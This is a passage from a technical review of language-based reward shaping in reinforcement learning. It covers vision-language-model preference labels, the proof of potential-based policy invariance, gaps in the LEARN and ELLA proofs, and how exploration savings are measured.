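where σ, the sigmoid function, squeezes any score into the range from 0 to 1. At the end of an episode the potential is 0. The factor 0.9 keeps it below the task reward of 1, so that reaching the goal remains worthwhile. If an action raises the score from 0 to 1, the potential rises from 0.45 to about 0.66, which gives a shaping reward of about 0.20 with γ = 0.99.

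Because the image network calculates the reward at each step, the large model only has to label the pairs. A run of one million steps needs about 5,000 labels. Changing the number of labels per batch from 20 to 10 or 40 made little difference on four tasks, but the agents learned more slowly with five. The two vision-language models, Ovis2 with 16 billion parameters and Qwen3-VL with 8 billion, each fit on a single 40 GB graphics processor.

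Only the reward depends on images. The policy gets the exact positions of the robot and objects as numbers, so the experiments don't show how well the method works for a robot that has to act from camera images.

### How accurate the labels were

To check the labels, Müller and Kudenko took 100 images per task from recordings of expert policies and had the vision-language model compare every pair in both orders. They calculated the correct answers from the simulator. The better image was the one with the object closer to its goal position or, if the object hadn't moved, the one with the gripper closer to the object.

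| Task | Model | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Open the microwave | Qwen3-VL | 75.3% |
| Turn on the top left burner | Qwen3-VL | 70.2% |
| Flip the light switch | Qwen3-VL | 60.4% |
| Press a button | Ovis2 | 59.4% |
| Open a window | Ovis2 | 54.7% |
| Open a door | Ovis2 | 48.5% |
| Open a drawer | Ovis2 | 47.7% |

Always choosing the same position would score 49.5%, so the labels for the door and the drawer were no better than chance. The first three tasks come from Franka Kitchen, a simulated kitchen full of other objects, and the other four from Meta-World. Qwen3-VL's better results don't necessarily mean that it is the better model, because its prompt told it to consider the state of the object first and the distance of the gripper second, the same rule that Müller and Kudenko used to calculate the correct answers. The Meta-World prompt contained no such rule.

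Ovis2 also had a strong bias towards the second image, which it chose in 81% to 94% of comparisons. Its accuracy on the window task was only 54.7%, but the published totals imply that it was right in more than 80% of the 639 comparisons, out of 10,000, in which it chose the first image. During training, the program draws the pairs in random order, so the automatic answers in favour of the second image tend to cancel out. The choices of the first image don't, so they can still teach the network a useful ranking. On the drawer task, the same calculation implies that Ovis2 was wrong more often than right when it chose the first image.

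Accuracy may be lower during training than in the table. An untrained agent mostly produces images of an arm waving near an untouched object, which are probably harder to rank than images from expert recordings, where the arm reaches for the object and moves it.

A little extra training may help if a vision-language model interprets images poorly. Klissarov and colleagues tested this on a Meta-World task where an agent trained on such a model's preferences succeeded only 15% of the time. They trained the model to describe images of the scene, and about 100 captioned images were enough to greatly improve the agent's performance.

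### The same kind of score, paid directly

Müller and Kudenko compared their method with RL-VLM-F, an earlier method that learns a score from the same kind of image comparisons but rewards the agent with the score itself at every step. RL-VLM-F was designed for environments without a task reward, so they added the task reward to the score for this comparison.

| Tasks | Score as a potential | Score paid directly |
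|---|---|---|
| Window, microwave | faster learning than without shaping | similar gains |
| Button, burner, light switch | faster learning than without shaping | interfered with learning a good policy |
| Door, drawer | slight gains | fell below training without shaping |

Using the score directly as a reward can keep the agent from learning the task. Suppose an image of the gripper hovering beside the button scores 0.6 after the sigmoid. If the agent receives that score at every step, 500 steps of hovering give it 300 before discounting, and an agent that has never pressed the button has little reason to try anything else. If the score is used as a potential instead, it becomes 0.54, and each further step of hovering gives 0.99 × 0.54 − 0.54, or about −0.005. The agent is then rewarded only once for approaching the button. In general, potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged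 even if the score is wrong, as the next section explains.

On the button task, the potential beat Meta-World's hand-designed reward, which uses exact positions. That reward isn't potential-based, and Müller and Kudenko suggest that it led agents to a worse policy. In the kitchen, learning with the potential was slower and less reliable than in Meta-World, even though the labels were more accurate. The kitchen robot has more joints to control, and more accurate labels don't make the right movements easier to find.

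These comparisons use learning curves from five runs per method, so small differences mean little. They also don't show whether RL-VLM-F would have caught up if the builder had tuned the weight of its score. A smaller weight would have made hovering less attractive.

### Deliberately wrong labels

To see how much accuracy the method needs, Müller and Kudenko replaced the vision-language model with a program that had access to the correct answers and flipped a chosen share of them at random. They used the door task, with 20 runs for each level of accuracy.

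Agents learned faster as label accuracy rose, with clear gains from 60% upwards. Below 50%, the potential pushed agents away from the goal, and at first they did worse than agents without shaping. They later recovered, and agents learned to open the door even when every label was wrong. A bad potential can slow early learning, but the agent still receives the full task reward when it reaches the goal by chance.

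A vision-language model with 60% accuracy could be more or less useful than this test suggests, depending on what it gets wrong. Random mistakes average out over thousands of labels, but a vision-language model tends to repeat its mistakes. If it always labels a shadow as an open door, more labels only reinforce the network's error.

Surprisingly, all the shaped agents, even those with labels that were always wrong, eventually outperformed the agents without shaping. Müller and Kudenko suggest that even a misleading potential makes the agent explore more efficiently. If so, some of the gain in their main experiments may come from having any changing reward, rather than from the goal text. The slight gains on the drawer task, where the labels were no better than chance, fit this explanation. A baseline with random labels on every task would have shown how much the text contributed.

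### Reusing one potential for many tasks

Both methods start again for each new task. *Improving Sample Efficiency of Reinforcement Learning with Background Knowledge* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a language model to produce one potential for a whole environment. The model isn't given the agent's task. It works from text descriptions of recorded episodes and general knowledge of what is useful, such as avoiding walls or, in a survival game, finding food.

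The model provided the potential in one of three ways: by writing code for it, choosing between pairs of short episodes, or suggesting goals that the agent might pursue. With suggested goals, the potential is higher when the current situation resembles one of them. All three methods sped up learning in BabyAI tasks on large maps, including tasks with purple objects and keys, which were not targets in the recordings. They also helped with picking up an object, although the recordings came only from tasks about going to one.

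Collecting the recordings takes many environment steps, which reduces this advantage. Zhang and colleagues trained an exploring agent for five million steps to collect them, but compared the final agents on maps of different sizes after only two million. The method therefore saves interaction only when several tasks share the potential, or when recordings that take fewer steps to collect are good enough. Recordings of random behaviour worked for the BabyAI tasks, but were less useful for crafting a pickaxe in the survival game Crafter, where random play rarely gets far enough to produce instructive episodes.

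*World Potential Model* (2026) is a more recent attempt to turn pretrained knowledge into potentials that measure progress.

### What each method needs

| | Wang and colleagues | Müller and Kudenko | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input from the environment | readable facts about the state | camera images | text descriptions of recorded episodes |
| Usual number of model calls | 1–4 per reward function | about 5,000 per million steps | 50 for code, 500 for goals, 2,000 for preferences |
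| Extra interaction | up to 1,500 trial episodes | none | recordings, made once per environment |
| Form of the reward | any bonuses or penalties | potential | potential |

Reward code is by far the cheapest option when the environment exposes its state. The three-model comparison by Wang and colleagues took 466 requests and cost an estimated $9.49 in total. The state doesn't have to be described in much detail. When they removed the text messages about events such as opening a door, success on DoorKey-8×8 fell by only two points, because the code could still check what the agent was carrying. On KeyCorridor, the average rose from 55% to 87%, but this may be chance, since the results varied widely and there were only five seeds.

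If there are no readable facts, image comparisons are more practical, and a small local model makes thousands of calls feasible. Zhang and colleagues' method also requires text descriptions, and someone has to write a program to produce them. The code and preference versions use these descriptions only for the recordings, but the goal version uses them throughout training. The goal version took about 25 hours on one task, compared with less than seven for the other two.

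A language model can also write the potential as code, which combines the low cost of code with the protection of a potential. Zhang and colleagues tried this. In Door Key, for example, the code could return 0 at the start, 0.3 when the agent has the key and 0.6 when the door is open, and a fixed formula would turn changes in these values into rewards. On some tasks, the code version was less stable than their versions based on preferences and goals, and it suffered most when they replaced GPT-4 with the weaker GPT-3.5. A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model couldn't write working code, but its preferences and goals were nearly as useful as those from the GPT models.

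## Keeping the optimal policy unchanged

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) wanted an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal, so they added a shaping reward for progress towards it. The agent learned to ride in a loop because it collected the reward whenever it moved closer to the goal and had no penalty for moving away. Looping earned more reward than reaching the goal, so the agent had learned a good policy for the shaped rewards but not for the intended task.

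A shaping reward avoids this problem if it has policy invariance, which means the shaped task and the original task have the same optimal policies. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that potential-based shaping has this property. They also proved that no other form of shaping reward is guaranteed to have it without further knowledge of the environment, because every other form changes the optimal policy in some environment. Another form may still be harmless in a particular environment, which is why the ELLA paper can claim policy invariance for ordinary bonuses under extra assumptions.

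### How the shaping rewards cancel

The potential-based shaping reward for moving from state s to state s′ is γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s). Over the first three steps of an episode, the discounted sum is

[γ·Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ·[γ·Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²·[γ·Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³·Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The potentials of s₁ and s₂ disappear because the agent receives each one on arrival and loses it again on departure, with the same discount. After N steps, the sum is

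γ^N·Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

If the potential is zero at the end of the episode, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent can't influence the state it starts in, so shaping changes the expected return of every policy by the same amount. The ranking of policies therefore stays the same, including which one is best. Starting the sum from a later state s gives −Φ(s) whichever action the agent takes there, so the comparison between actions in that state doesn't change either.

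The Door Key potential from the previous section is 0 at the start, 0.3 with the key and 0.6 with the door open. For simplicity, we assume that each stage takes one step and γ = 0.99.

| Step | Potential | Shaping reward | After discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the key | 0 → 0.3 | 0.297 | 0.297 |
| Open the door | 0.3 → 0.6 | 0.294 | 0.291 |
| Reach the goal | 0.6 → 0 | −0.600 | −0.588 |
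| Total | | | 0 |

The agent gets its encouragement early and pays it back at the goal, where the task reward makes up for the loss.

Under this rule, the agent can't gain shaping reward by moving in a loop. If it leaves a state with a potential of 0.5 and returns 20 steps later, the discounted shaping rewards for the loop add up to 0.99²⁰ × 0.5 − 0.5, or about −0.09.

The rule also fixes the unnecessary key in the section on narrations. There, bonuses of 0.05 per step made the agent fetch a key for an unlocked door, because the longer route earned 1.02 and the direct route 0.91. If the builder replaces the bonuses with a potential of 0.05 for each completed step and sets it to zero at the end, the longer route's total goes back to 0.82 and the direct route's stays at 0.91, ignoring discounting as before. The agent may still try the key first, but it no longer has a reason to keep doing so.

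### Conditions for the cancellation

The potential has to be zero in every state where an episode can end. Otherwise the term γ^N·Φ(s_N) stays in the return, and the agent gains by ending the episode in a high-potential state, whether or not it has finished the task. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, credit this condition to Grześ (2017) and also apply it to episodes cut short by a time limit.

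Before setting the potential to zero at a time limit, the builder should check how the algorithm handles time limits. Some algorithms treat them as an interruption and add an estimate of the reward that would have followed. Once the agent has learned the shaped values, that estimate already contains −Φ for the last state, so the potential should keep its normal value there.

The γ in the shaping reward also has to match the one the agent uses to discount its return. If a designer omits it and uses Φ(s′) − Φ(s), the agent receives an extra (1 − γ)·Φ for each visit to a state. With γ = 0.99, an agent that stays at a potential of 0.9 for 100 steps collects about 0.57 in extra discounted reward.

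The potential may change during training, as it does when a network keeps learning from new labels. Devlin and Kudenko (2012) showed that policy invariance still holds if the program subtracts exactly what it added. For example, if a state's potential is 0.5 when the agent enters and an update raises it to 0.7 before the agent leaves, the program must still subtract 0.5. If it subtracts 0.7, the agent loses 0.2 solely because of the update. In VLM-PBRS, Müller and Kudenko avoid this mismatch by recalculating all the stored shaping rewards with the newest potential after each update.

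The potential can depend only on the state. For example, the current grid doesn't show whether the agent has ever picked up the key if the agent has since dropped it. The potential can still use this information if the state includes a record of past events. LEARN's proof relies on including this record in the state.

### LEARN's proof

LEARN's potential depends on the proportion of each action the agent has taken since the episode began, so two agents in the same spot on the screen can have different potentials. In their proof, Goyal and colleagues define a larger task whose state is the original state plus a count of how often the agent has taken each action. The counts don't affect the game, so a policy that is optimal in the original task is also optimal in the larger one. LEARN's potential is an ordinary function of the state there, so the result of Ng and colleagues applies.

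This argument is sound, but Goyal and colleagues don't mention giving the counts to the policy. The cancellation still works without them, because it depends only on the rewards the agent receives, but learning becomes harder. Pressing left at the same spot may earn a positive shaping reward in one episode and a negative one in another, and the agent can't predict which. Giving it only the shares wouldn't be enough, because an extra step to the left changes them much more at step 10 than at step 200.

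A more serious gap is that the paper gives the same formula for every step and doesn't mention setting the potential to zero at the end of the episode. Unless it is set to zero, the potential of the final action mix stays in the return, multiplied by γ^N and λ.

The following example and its numbers are invented, not taken from the paper. Let γ = 0.99, λ = 1 and the starting potential be 0. One route reaches the goal in 50 steps, but its actions match the instruction poorly, so the potential ends at −0.8. A second route takes 80 steps and matches the instruction well, so the potential ends at 0.9. The last column shows an agent that matches the instruction as well as the second route does but runs out of time after 80 steps without reaching the goal.

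| | 50-step success | 80-step success | 80-step failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted task reward | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Left over from shaping | −0.48 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Total | 0.13 | 0.85 | 0.40 |

The task reward is higher for the 50-step route, but the total is much higher for the 80-step route. Even the failed attempt has a higher total than the 50-step route. In this example, λ would have to be below about 0.18 for the 50-step route to have a higher total than the 80-step route. If the last potential were set to zero, the 50-step route would have the higher total at any λ.

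This gap in the written proof doesn't show that anything went wrong in the experiments. The code may handle the last step differently from the formula, and in many of the tasks the best route may have matched the instruction. But anyone who reimplements LEARN from the paper should add the zero, and anyone who reuses the public code should check what it does when an episode ends.

### ELLA's limit on the size of the bonus

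ELLA adds bonuses of λ instead of using a potential, and it subtracts them only after a success. Mirchandani and colleagues therefore need λ to be small enough that no failed episode has a higher return than an optimal policy's success.

They derive the limit from the worst case on each side. In a failed episode, the agent can earn the bonus for each subtask in the pool G_ℓ at most once, and discounting only makes the bonuses smaller, so the total is at most λ·|G_ℓ|, where |G_ℓ| is the number of subtasks. The slowest possible success takes all H steps of the episode and earns the task reward r_H, which is worth γ^H·r_H after discounting. The failure is worth less if

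λ < γ^H·r_H / |G_ℓ|

In one-room Put Next, H is 128, the pool has 36 subtasks, and a success on the last step earns 2 after BabyAI's scaling. With γ = 0.99, the limit is 0.276 × 2 / 36, or about 0.015.

The main experiments used λ = 0.25, more than 16 times as much. Mirchandani and colleagues allow for this by pointing out that an optimal policy rarely needs the whole episode. Replacing H with a shorter time M raises the limit for two reasons, since an earlier success earns a larger reward and loses less to discounting:

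| Longest optimal solution (M) | Task reward | Limit on λ |
|---|---|---|
| 128 steps | 2.0 | 0.015 |
| 100 steps | 5.9 | 0.06 |
| 40 steps | 14.4 | 0.27 |

So 0.25 is within the limit if the best policy always finishes in about 40 steps or fewer. That assumption seems reasonable for a single room, since BabyAI's scripted expert averaged 12.4 steps on a similar task.

The value of 0.5 for Open-and-Pick and Sequence is harder to justify. Their pools contain 48 and 42 subtasks, so bonuses could total up to 24 and 21 under the formula, while even an instant success earns at most 20. λ = 0.5 therefore exceeds the limit however short the solution is. The guarantee then depends on how many subtasks the agent could complete in one episode, which is fewer because the rooms contain only some of the possible objects. Mirchandani and colleagues suggest using a tighter estimate of this number.

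However, a tighter count protects less against classifier errors. With the full count, false positives cannot push the total over the limit, because each subtask is rewarded only once even if the classifier marks them all as complete. If the builder counts only the objects in the room, a false positive for an absent object can push the total over.

### When the outcome depends on chance

In their proof, Mirchandani and colleagues compare the returns of single episodes. Any failure is worth less than an optimal success, so an agent that can succeed should do so. But if outcomes depend on chance, the agent has to choose between policies that each lead to some successes and some failures, and the failures of one policy may earn much more than those of another.

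Here is a counterexample, again with invented numbers. Suppose γ = 1, a success is worth 1, and there are ten subtasks with λ = 0.09. The formula allows any λ below 0.1, so it allows this bonus.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 50% | 40% |
| Subtasks completed in a failure | 0 | 10 |
| Expected return without shaping | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Expected return with shaping | 0.5 | 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.94 |

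Policy B is worse at the task, but the shaped reward strongly favours it. For the shaped reward to favour A, λ would have to be below about 0.017. If B succeeded 49% of the time instead of 40%, λ would have to be below 0.002. The safe limit depends on the gap between the policies' success rates, which the builder usually doesn't know. No formula based only on the time limit and the number of subtasks can therefore guarantee policy invariance here.

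This matters even in BabyAI, where each move has a predictable result. The agent sees only part of the rooms, so the same search plan may find the blue box in one layout and run out of time in another, which looks like chance to the agent. The risk is probably small if a good policy succeeds in nearly every layout, because it has few failures to compare. The risk is larger for a robot that often drops things, or for a task that even the best policy fails half the time. EAGER also leaves the bonuses in place after a failure, so the same warning applies to it.

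Subtracting the bonuses after every episode would restore the guarantee, but every failure would then have a return of zero.

### Why learning can still be slow

That objection to subtracting after failures also applies to potential-based shaping. Suppose the agent has never succeeded, and the potential is zero whenever an episode ends. From any state s, the remaining shaping rewards then add up to −Φ(s), no matter what the agent does. An algorithm that waits for the episode to end and scores each action by the total reward that followed would score all actions in s equally, just as it would without shaping.

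Shaping helps when the algorithm updates an action's value before the later loss that cancels the shaping reward. Q-learning, for example, uses the next reward plus an estimate of later rewards. When the agent picks up the key, it gets a positive reward immediately, but the estimate for the next state doesn't yet include the later loss. The agent therefore picks up the key more often for a while, and if it reaches the goal during that time, the task reward then guides its learning. Many policy gradient algorithms, including PPO as commonly used, combine actual rewards with such estimates. The more weight an algorithm gives to actual rewards from the rest of the episode, the less it should benefit from a potential.

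Wiewiora (2003) found that, for a fixed potential, shaping is equivalent to adding the potential to the agent's starting estimates and then training on the original reward. The potential acts like a first guess about which states are good, and experience gradually corrects it. The better the guess, the less exploration the agent needs. When Müller and Kudenko gave their agents only wrong labels, for instance, the agents started slowly but still learned the task.

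The guarantee also doesn't cover the policy an agent has when training stops. Most experiments end after a fixed number of steps, often before the agent has found the optimal policy, and training with neural networks may never find it. LEARN slowed learning significantly on one of its 15 tasks, where the score matched the descriptions poorly, and a proof of invariance wouldn't have prevented that. On another task, Goyal and colleagues added random noise to the potential, with a standard deviation of up to 1.0 on a scale from −1 to 1. LEARN still beat the agent without language under considerable noise. Random errors partly average out, though, so a network that consistently gets the same word wrong would probably do more harm.

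### Matching the potential to the agent's first estimates

Müller and Kudenko studied how the starting estimates affect learning. They began with an ideal potential, the true value of each state under the optimal policy. With this potential, every optimal action gets a shaped reward of 0 and every other action gets less, so an agent should be able to learn the task by trying each action once.

Müller and Kudenko tested this with Q-learning on a 25×25 grid. When all the estimates started at 1 or at −1, the agent didn't find the optimal policy within 100,000 steps, even with perfect guidance. Starting at 1, the agent lowers its estimate of every action it tries, including the right one, so it has to try them all repeatedly. If it starts at −1, almost any action raises its estimate, and it tends to stick with whichever it tried first. Starting at 0 worked quickly but took a long time to settle,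 because untried actions looked as good as the optimal ones. They report that starting at 0.01 solved this, although their explanation calls for a value slightly below zero.

The condition behind these results is simple. Call the starting estimate Q₀. The first time the agent tries an action, Q-learning compares Q₀ with the shaped reward plus γ·Q₀. The estimate goes up only if

shaped reward > (1 − γ)·Q₀

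With γ = 0.99 and Q₀ = 1, an action has to receive a reward above 0.01 to look better than an untried one, so a useful step that raises the potential only slightly will look worse.

Müller and Kudenko fix this by adding the constant b / (γ − 1) to the potential of all nonterminal states. This changes the reward of each ordinary step by b but keeps the order of their potentials the same. Setting b = (1 − γ)·Q₀ − r, where r is the task reward on an ordinary step, makes the shaped reward positive for steps that make progress and negative for steps that lose it, as long as the changes in potential are large enough. When the task reward is sparse and the estimates start at 0, b is 0, so no correction is needed.

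A large shift also gives the agent extra reward for ending an episode anywhere. With b = 1 and γ = 0.99, the shift lowers the potential of every ordinary state by 100 but leaves the potential at the end of an episode at zero, so the extra reward is 100. In theory, this balances the rewards the agent would have received by continuing. In a grid with a reward of −1 per step, however, some agents got stuck returning to the spot where time had run out in an earlier episode. Other agents in the same test learned the task very quickly.

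They also tested the shift with neural networks, using ten runs for each setting:

| Task | Task reward per step | Potential | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole (balance a pole on a cart) | +1 | higher when the pole is upright | b of 0 or less beat no shaping; any positive b failed |
| Mountain Car (rock a car out of a valley) | −1 | higher at higher speed | only b = 0 and b = 1 solved the task reliably; b = 1 was best |

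Both results fit the formula, since b should be roughly the negative of the reward per step. Untrained networks mostly gave estimates between −1 and 1 in these tasks, so the Q₀ term was only about ±0.01.

### How large the potential should be

The potential also has to be small enough compared with the task reward. The agent loses Φ(s) when it enters the goal from state s, so if Φ(s) is 1.5 and the goal reward is 1, the final step has a reward of −0.5. The optimal policy is still the same, but the agent is penalized when it first reaches the goal. Müller and Kudenko derive that the potential should stay between 0 and 1 when the goal reward is 1, there are no other rewards and value estimates start at 0. The potential in VLM-PBRS follows this advice, with a maximum of 0.9.

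A high potential near the goal is a bigger problem in Door Key, because the reward for success shrinks with time. Success on the last allowed step earns 0.1, so if the potential in front of the goal is 0.6, the shaped reward for that step is −0.5. Early in training, an agent that moves almost at random will often arrive late. A builder could lower the potential, which would weaken the guidance, or give a constant reward for success during training if the time taken matters little.

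A potential that is too flat causes a different problem. If the potential rises from Φ to Φ + δ, the shaping reward is positive only if

δ > Φ·(1 − γ) / γ

Suppose a robot's potential rises evenly from 0 to 0.9 as it completes a task, and γ = 0.99. If the task takes 50 steps, the potential rises by 0.018 per step and every step earns a positive shaping reward. If it takes 500 steps, the potential rises by only 0.0018 per step, and once it passes about 0.18, the robot gets a negative shaping reward even when it moves in the right direction. Standing still would earn an even lower reward, but an agent that assigns untried actions a value of 0 may abandon the right action to try one of them.

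A negative potential causes the opposite error. LEARN's score can be as low as −1. An agent whose actions match the instruction badly, with a score of −0.8, gets a reward of 0.99 × (−0.8) + 0.8 = 0.008 for every step that leaves the score unchanged. Steps that lower the score slightly can also earn a positive reward.

Müller and Kudenko reduce the problem by using an exponential function of the potential, 32^Φ in their experiments. At γ = 0.99, any rise of more than about 0.003 in the original potential then earns a positive reward, no matter how high the potential is. If the original potential runs from 0 to 1, the exponential potential runs from 1 to 32, so someone using a goal reward of 1 would also need to scale it down. Dividing the exponential potential by a constant doesn't affect which steps earn a positive reward.

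### Fading out bad advice

Many language-based rewards don't come as potentials. A language model may simply rate each action, or a program may pay for each match with the text. Harutyunyan and colleagues (2015) tried to make any such reward safe with a method called dynamic potential-based advice. It learns a potential Φ(s, a) for each pair of state and action, such that the change in potential from one step to the next equals the advice:

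γ·Φ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = R_advice

The agent ends up receiving the advice as its shaping reward, apparently with a guarantee that the optimal policy stays the same. That guarantee seems doubtful, because it would also make the bicycle reward harmless.

Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, found the mistake. After the cancellation, −Φ(s, a) remains. If the potential depends only on the state, this term is the same for every action available to the agent. Here it differs between actions, so the agent has to add Φ(s, a) back before choosing. Harutyunyan and colleagues had argued that adding the potential's initial value was enough. That value was zero, so in practice they added nothing. Behboudian and colleagues show that the agent has to add the current value.

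The problem appeared in a test on a four-cell grid, where the advice rewarded every move away from the goal. The original method never settled on the optimal policy, even with more exploration. The corrected method did, but with good advice it learned more slowly than an agent with no advice. The agent adds back the latest potential, which has become more negative since the program used it for the shaping reward. This discourages the actions that the advice recommends. The original experiments used only good advice, so they couldn't reveal that bad advice changed the final policy. Builders should therefore test a new shaping reward with deliberately bad text.

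Their alternative, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), leaves the reward alone. The agent learns one set of values Q from the task reward and another set from the advice. When it chooses greedily, it picks the action with the highest

Q(s, a) + ξ·A(s, a)

where A is the learned value of the advice. (Behboudian and colleagues write this with a minus sign because they store the advice as a negative number.) The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode, so it reaches zero after C episodes. From then on, the agent acts only on what it has learned from the task reward.

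The survey *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) accepts both the criticism of the older method and the case for PIES. Under PIES's conditions, the agent reaches an optimal policy even after misleading advice, and good advice can still speed up learning. But the guarantee of optimality holds only in the long run, and the builder has to choose C. *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that a fixed schedule wastes time on bad advice and may drop good advice too early.

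Dropping the advice too early is especially risky when rewards are sparse. If ξ reaches zero before the agent's first success, all the values in Q are still zero, and the agent goes back to exploring at random. I'd therefore fade ξ according to the agent's success rate rather than the number of episodes, with a maximum number of episodes in case the advice is useless.

Designers can do something similar with any language-based reward by lowering λ to zero during training. This is easier than PIES because it needs only one set of values, but those values still include the old bonuses and take time to adjust. If the algorithm reuses stored experience, the program should also recalculate the stored rewards with the new λ. If the success rate drops as λ falls, that would suggest the agent had been relying on the bonuses.

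### Which payment rules keep the optimal policy

The table assumes that the agent can reach an optimal policy at all. None of the rules guarantees that it will get there faster.

| Payment rule | Are the optimal policies the same? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus for every match with the text | No guarantee | The agent can collect bonuses in a loop |
| One bonus per subtask and episode | No guarantee, but the total is limited | Unnecessary subtasks can still pay |
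| Potential difference, zero at the end of the episode | Yes, for any potential | Gives little help to algorithms that use only full returns |
| Potential difference, not zero at the end | No guarantee | The agent gains by ending with a high potential |
| Potential based on past events, zero at the end | Yes, with the past as part of the state | Rewards look random if the policy can't see the past |
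| Bonuses subtracted after successes only | Yes, if λ is below ELLA's limit and chance plays no role | Failures with many bonuses can favour a worse policy |
| Bonuses subtracted after every episode | Yes | All failures have the same return |
| Dynamic potential-based advice, original version | No | Bad advice can change the final policy |
| Dynamic potential-based advice, corrected | Yes | Good advice slowed learning in a small test |
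| Advice or λ that fades to zero | Yes, once it has faded | The schedule may be too short or too long |

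## Measuring how much exploration is saved

A language-based reward can leave the optimal policy unchanged and still be useless, because the agent may learn no faster with it. To find out, a builder trains the same agent with and without the reward and compares the learning curves, which plot performance against environment steps. Researchers usually reduce each curve to one of four numbers:

- Steps to a threshold: the number of steps before the success rate first reaches a chosen level, such as 80%.
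- Area under the learning curve: the space between the curve and the horizontal axis, which is larger when the agent improves early.
- Successes within a budget: the number of successful episodes in a fixed number of steps.
- Final success rate: the share of episodes that succeed at the end of training, preferably with learning switched off.

### One pair of curves, different winners

In a hypothetical example, agent A trains with a language-based reward and agent B trains without one, each for a million steps. Every episode lasts 100 steps, so each fifth of an agent's training contains 2,000 episodes.

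| Training steps | Success rate of A | Success rate of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0–200,000 | 20% | 0% |
| 200,000–400,000 | 60% | 20% |
| 400,000–600,000 | 60% | 70% |
| 600,000–800,000 | 60% | 90% |
| 800,000–1,000,000 | 60% | 95% |

A learns early and then gets stuck, perhaps because it still goes after the bonuses. B starts late and ends up with a much better policy. If we count a threshold as reached at the end of the first period at or above it, the measures come out like this:

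| Measure | A | B | Better agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps to 50% success | 400,000 | 600,000 | A |
| Steps to 80% success | never | 800,000 | B |
| Successes in a million steps | 5,200 | 5,500 | B |
| Area under the running total of successes | 2.28 billion | 1.71 billion | A |
| Final success rate | 60% | 95% | B |

The area also depends on which measure the curve plots. B has the larger area under the success-rate curve, averaging 55% against A's 52%. But A's area is a third larger than B's under the running total of successes, the measure Goyal and colleagues used for LEARN, because a success at step 100,000 adds nine times as much to that area as one at step 900,000.

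The number of successes within a budget also depends on how quickly the agent succeeds. A success usually ends the episode, so an agent that always succeeds in 50 steps gets twice as many successes as one that always succeeds in 100, although both have a success rate of 100%.

The step of the first success measures exploration most directly, followed by the step at which the agent reaches a low success rate. The final success rate is the better check for lasting harm. Reporting both takes little extra work and would reveal the problem with agent A.

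### Runs that never succeed

A run that never reaches the threshold has no step count to include in an average. Suppose three runs reach it after 200,000, 250,000 and 300,000 steps, and two others fail within a budget of a million. Leaving out the failures gives an average of 250,000, while counting each as a million gives 550,000. If the same two runs also failed with a budget of two million, the average would rise to 950,000. The median over all five runs is 300,000 with either budget. It stays meaningful as long as more than half of the runs succeed, but readers still need to know how many failed.

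Average success rates are also unstable when runs end near 0% or 100%. With five runs, one more success raises the average by about 20 points. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) examines the interquartile mean, which drops the best and worst quarters of the runs and averages the rest. It needs fewer runs than the median to reach a small uncertainty. The paper also tests bootstrap intervals, which estimate uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the existing runs. These intervals were good with about ten runs but too narrow with three.

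Every measure should use the task reward alone, because counting the shaping reward would make an agent like the one that walked in circles in Door Key look successful. If the task reward shrinks with time, its average can still be ambiguous. An average of 0.45 in Door Key could mean that the agent always succeeds after 61% of the allowed steps, or that it succeeds half the time after 11% of them. Giving the success rate and the episode length separately is clearer.

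### Language against other exploration bonuses

If an agent with language shaping beats one without shaping, that shows only that some extra reward helped. *Improving Intrinsic Exploration with Language Abstractions* (Mu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) therefore builds language versions of two strong exploration methods that don't use language and compares each with its original.

In the first method, AMIGo, a teacher network picks a grid square, and the agent gets a bonus for reaching it. The teacher earns reward for squares that take the agent a while to reach, so the targets get harder as the agent improves. In the language version, L-AMIGo, the teacher picks a message such as "pick up the key" instead of a square.

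The second method, NovelD, gives a bonus when the agent moves from a familiar state to a less familiar one. It measures familiarity with random network distillation (RND), in which one network learns to predict the output of another whose weights are random and fixed. The prediction errors are larger in states the agent has rarely visited. The language version, L-NovelD, keeps this bonus and adds a second one for unfamiliar messages.

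Mu and colleagues used six MiniGrid tasks and seven from MiniHack, a collection of small tasks set in NetHack, with five runs per method and task. The agents get no instruction. Instead, the environment produces a message when something happens. These messages are always true but mostly irrelevant. A MiniGrid task requires only 6 to 12 of the 652 possible messages, and MiniHack's include "that is a silly thing to zap". These are the interquartile means of the task reward:

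| Method | MiniGrid | MiniHack | All 13 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMIGo | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| L-AMIGo | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| NovelD | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.41 |
| L-NovelD | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.76 |

Overall, L-AMIGo improves on AMIGo by 47% and L-NovelD improves on NovelD by 85%, and both gains are statistically significant. The 85% gain is so high partly because NovelD scored 0.00 on five of the 13 tasks. L-NovelD scored between 0.50 and 0.97 on four of those and also failed on the fifth. On the smallest KeyCorridor task, all four methods ended between 0.86 and 0.90, but L-AMIGo learned faster than AMIGo, as measured by the area under the curve.

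Mu and colleagues conclude that language generally helps more in larger environments, but the evidence is mixed. In the largest KeyCorridor, adding language raised NovelD's score from 0.00 to 0.88, but AMIGo's only from 0.92 to 0.93. The interquartile mean can also hide failures. L-AMIGo scored 1.00 on one MiniHack task, but its interval extends down to 0.00, so at least one of its five runs must have failed.

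### How much of the gain came from the words

Mu and colleagues ran several further tests that separate the possible sources of the gain.

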